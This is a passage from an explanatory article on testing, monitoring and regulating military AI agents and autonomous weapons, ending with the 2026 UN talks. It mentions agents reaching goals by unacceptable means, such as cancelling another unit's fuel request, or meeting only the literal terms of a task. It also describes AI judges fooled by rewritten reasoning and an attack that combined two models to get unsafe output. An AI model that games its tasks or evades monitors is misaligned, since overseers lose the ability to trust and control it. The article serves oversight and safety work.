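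Their remedy is to make narrower claims about what the agent can do. For example, exercises could support the claim that the agent can be allowed to propose supply routes for one brigade, in a region whose roads it has on file, if staff clear its memory every day. Developers of self-driving cars similarly state the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed, then draw test scenarios from that range. The method is harder to use in war because an enemy tries to push the agent outside its stated range, whereas road types and weather patterns are fairly stable.

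A smaller mission involves fewer sources, tools and other agents, so less emergent behaviour is possible. But a smaller mission doesn't help testers discover the emergent behaviour that remains.

### Checking every step

An agent can produce an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. It might, for instance, produce a sound supply plan only by cancelling another unit's fuel request. Testers can catch this if they record all the agent's sources, messages and actions in order. They can then check, for example, whether the agent always consulted the list of protected sites before it proposed a target, even if its wording differed from run to run.

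Reading thousands of such records takes a long time, so some testers have a language model judge them. Richard and colleagues report that when Lù and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges with human experts, no judge did well on every kind of task. They also report that Khalifa and colleagues (2026) raised judges' false positive rate by up to 90% by rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to pick out records for people to read, but not to certify a system.

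Complete records are most useful after an emergent failure, because investigators can trace which message led to which action. Before a failure, testers can only search for sequences that someone has already defined as wrong. For example, anyone reading only bordeebook's pricing log would have seen a program that followed its rule correctly every day.

Engineers can also enforce rules while the system runs. A separate program checks each action before the agent's tools carry it out, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. For example, it might block a target if nobody has reviewed the intelligence in the past 30 days. That rule could have stopped a strike like the one in Minab, which was based on old data. The engineers don't have to foresee the agent's plan, because the rule applies to every plan.

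But they can only enforce precise rules, such as "no target without a recent review". An instruction like "do what the commander intended" is hard to program. Rules about single actions can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over many actions, as in the exchange of drone waves between Red and Blue, where every wave was a permitted reply to the one before.

### Noticing that a system has changed

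To detect a change, testers first need to know how much the system's choices vary when nothing has changed. They run it many times on the same task, with the same software, tools and starting memory. Suppose a planning agent chose the northern route in 70 of 100 runs when the army approved the agent, and in 55 of 100 six months later. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. With only 20 runs each time, a drop from 14 to 11 could easily be chance.

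A monitoring program can make such comparisons continuously, but it can miss slow changes if it compares each week only with the previous one. If the alarm is set at a change of three percentage points, an agent that shifts by one point a week can move 26 points in half a year without setting it off. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed reference as well. This can be a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as the army approved it. Staff give the twin a sample of the real inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. If the two disagree more often than two runs of the twin disagree with each other, the agent's accumulated memory has probably changed its behaviour.

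The comparison doesn't show whether the change is for the worse, since the agent may have learned something true about the enemy. Testers can look for the cause by changing only the contents of the agent's memory. Dabas and colleagues (2026) did this, with a memory-free agent for comparison, and traced changes in behaviour to what agents had stored.

A large enough change should then trigger a new approval, even if nobody has modified the software. Richard and colleagues take this idea partly from aviation and nuclear power. They regard setting the threshold as a major unsolved problem, because it has to be high enough that the army isn't constantly retesting but low enough that the retest comes before any harm occurs.

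Armies can limit that harm by fielding a system in stages. An agent might first write plans that nobody uses, then advise one brigade, then several. Each stage gives it real inputs while it can still do little damage. However, some behaviour appears only in groups above a certain size. The small robots that moved towards a beacon did so only in groups of at least five, so a trial with three would not have revealed the movement. Similarly, agents in four headquarters may compete for the same helicopters, which a trial with a single agent would not reveal.

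### Testing the whole group

AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), which Richard and colleagues cite, two AI models each complied with less than 3% of attempts to misuse them, but an attacker who used them in combination got unsafe output 43% of the time. Tests of either model alone would have badly underestimated the danger, although the experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than models working together in a military headquarters.

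Testers therefore have to examine the whole group together. They can vary who reports to whom, since the software that connects agents can affect performance about as much as the choice of model. They can also insert a known error into one agent's message, such as a supply report of 500 shells instead of 50, and follow it to see whether the next agent flags the number or repeats it with more confidence. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such groups into 14 types, which testers can use as a checklist, though it will help less with new kinds of failure.

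The performance of a group of agents also varies so much from run to run that the real effects of a design are hard to detect. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) found that for seven of ten recent methods of coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than this variation. If testers can't tell whether a design improves the group's average performance, they have little chance of spotting a rare interaction in a few trials.

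Richard and colleagues describe ways to look for symptoms of emergent behaviour. Rath (2026) proposes twelve measures of a group's behaviour, including how consistent its answers are, which tools it uses and how well its members coordinate. A decline in these measures may mean that the agents have begun to meet the literal terms of their task without achieving its purpose. Shukla (2025) found that monitors that adjust their own alarm thresholds detected four kinds of anomaly, including drift from the goal and breaches of safety rules, faster than monitors with fixed thresholds. These methods have not been tested in military command.

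They can also miss it when a group does something new and harmful while its answers stay consistent and its members coordinate well, as happened with the two booksellers' programs.

### Weapons that keep learning

The drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia chose targets without an operator, but Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that neither incident involved AI that adapted to battlefield data. A weapon that adapted in this way could become a version nobody had tested.

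The case for weapons that keep learning in the field is that enemies adapt too. If a recogniser stops learning in January and the enemy invents new camouflage in March, its errors will increase until engineers release a new version. A weapon that is still learning might adjust within a few sorties.

But combat is a poor way to train a weapon, because often nobody corrects its mistakes. If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, attacks it and stores the image as another example of a tank, it becomes more likely to attack the next bus. Enemies can also distort what a learning system observes, and Areej lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to do this. For example, an enemy might set out harmless decoy tanks until the drones learn to ignore real ones.

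Systems that keep learning also need much more testing. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If an army updates its whole fleet every month and repeats the trials each time, it needs 3,588 trials a year. If 200 drones each learn separately and change every month, it needs 717,600. Separate learning makes the drones less likely to share a flaw, but, as with a fleet of mixed designs, testing or correcting one drone no longer covers the rest. If the drones share what they learn, they stay alike, and a false lesson spreads to all of them.

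An army has options between a weapon that never changes and one that changes during an attack. Richard and colleagues describe systems in which the parts that control action stay fixed while other parts adapt. They also point to American rules for medical devices, which let regulators approve a limited range of future changes in advance. Under similar rules for drones, an army could collect images in the field, retrain the recogniser at a base, test it on old and new scenes, and send the new version to a few units first.

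Helmer and colleagues expect that testers will have to repeat their work whenever the context of use changes, perhaps quickly and in the war zone. The enemy's new camouflage would keep working during the retest. A delay of some days seems acceptable for a drone that hunts vehicles near towns, in exchange for knowing which version is in the air, but it is harder to accept for a gun that has to stop a type of missile first seen yesterday.

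The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a set of draft rules from the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) at the UN. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". But a drone ordered to attack tanks may keep that order and still change what it classifies as a tank, and the wording doesn't settle whether this counts as changing a mission parameter. If the drone began to classify buses as tanks, it could attack one even though its written order hadn't changed. Another clause calls for legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, but a drone that learns in mid-flight may change before anyone can review it.

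### Limits that need no forecast

The same draft would limit the number, duration and area of the attacks a weapon can make by itself, and the types of target it can attack. These limits reduce the possible harm even if nobody can predict the software's mistakes.

Suppose a search area contains no civilians at first, and on average one civilian vehicle an hour enters every 50 square kilometres. A drone searches A square kilometres for T hours and can make at most k attacks. Then

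expected attacks on civilian vehicles ≤ the smaller of (A × T ÷ 50) and k

If the drone searches 10 square kilometres for one hour, it will meet 0.2 civilian vehicles on average. Even if it mistook all of them for tanks, ten such missions would produce about two wrong attacks. If it searches 100 square kilometres for five hours, it will meet ten civilian vehicles on average, and in the same worst case only its ammunition would limit the number of wrong attacks. A commander needs a good estimate of the traffic to use this calculation, but no knowledge of the software. Commanders usually know more about the area than about the software, although their estimate will be too low if a column of refugees arrives.

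The limit on attacks has to cover the whole fleet, because 200 drones that can each attack once could still make 200 wrong attacks if they share a flaw. Something simpler than the recogniser also has to enforce the limits. A battery that runs out or a magazine with two rounds limits a drone whatever its software does. A boundary on a digital map works only while the drone can determine its position, and an enemy can interfere with its navigation.

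Limiting the area won't help if people choose the wrong one. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian operators apparently sent the drone to a small, specific place, a petrol station where civilians were buying fuel.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) combines such limits with bans. The ICRC supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also wants the functions that identify and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable" and tested in realistic and varied surroundings.

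The ICRC also wants two rules missing from the experts' next draft, dated July 2026. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other, which the ICRC says appeared in earlier drafts, would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, so a weapon that attacks only tanks depends less on information that may be out of date. A civilian bus, by contrast, can be a lawful target while it carries troops and go back to carrying passengers an hour later.

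### What the limits cost

The main objection is that armies would give up military advantage by accepting limits. A drone that must stay within 10 square kilometres can't follow a tank that drives out, and an enemy who guesses the size of the area will keep moving. An army that obeys the limits may also lose out to one that doesn't, which is the same problem that a one-sided pause would create between Red and Blue.

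Russia took a similar view at a meeting in September to prepare for the UN review conference. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, including for humanitarian law, and no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia accepted that people must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

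Supporters of limits can reply that much of the advantage remains. A commander can still search 100 square kilometres by authorising ten areas of 10, but somebody has to check recent information about each one. Inside those areas, the drones can still work without a radio link and in greater numbers than an army could pilot by hand. The guns that defend warships from missiles already work within narrow limits without being less useful. Limits also protect the army's own soldiers, who may be the people nearest to a drone that goes wrong.

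This reply is weaker for the ICRC's rules about targets. Under those rules, an army could not send an autonomous weapon against an ordinary lorry full of shells, and the test near Bakhmut, in which drones hunted soldiers, would have been illegal. Obeying them would be a real sacrifice for an army that faces infantry attacks every day while jamming cuts off its piloted drones. The ICRC answers that the law already forbids attacks on people who surrender, and that an army should not use a weapon likely to attack them merely because the weapon is effective.

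### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The government experts held their last meeting under their old mandate in September 2026, and their draft still contained limits on scale, targets, time, space and number of attacks. In Human Rights Watch's statement to that meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged governments to keep these limits, along with provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

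The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus that week. It defined lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed that the law requires human judgement and control. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

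In November, the review conference had to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate".

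On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a process outside the convention, where a single state could not block the result.
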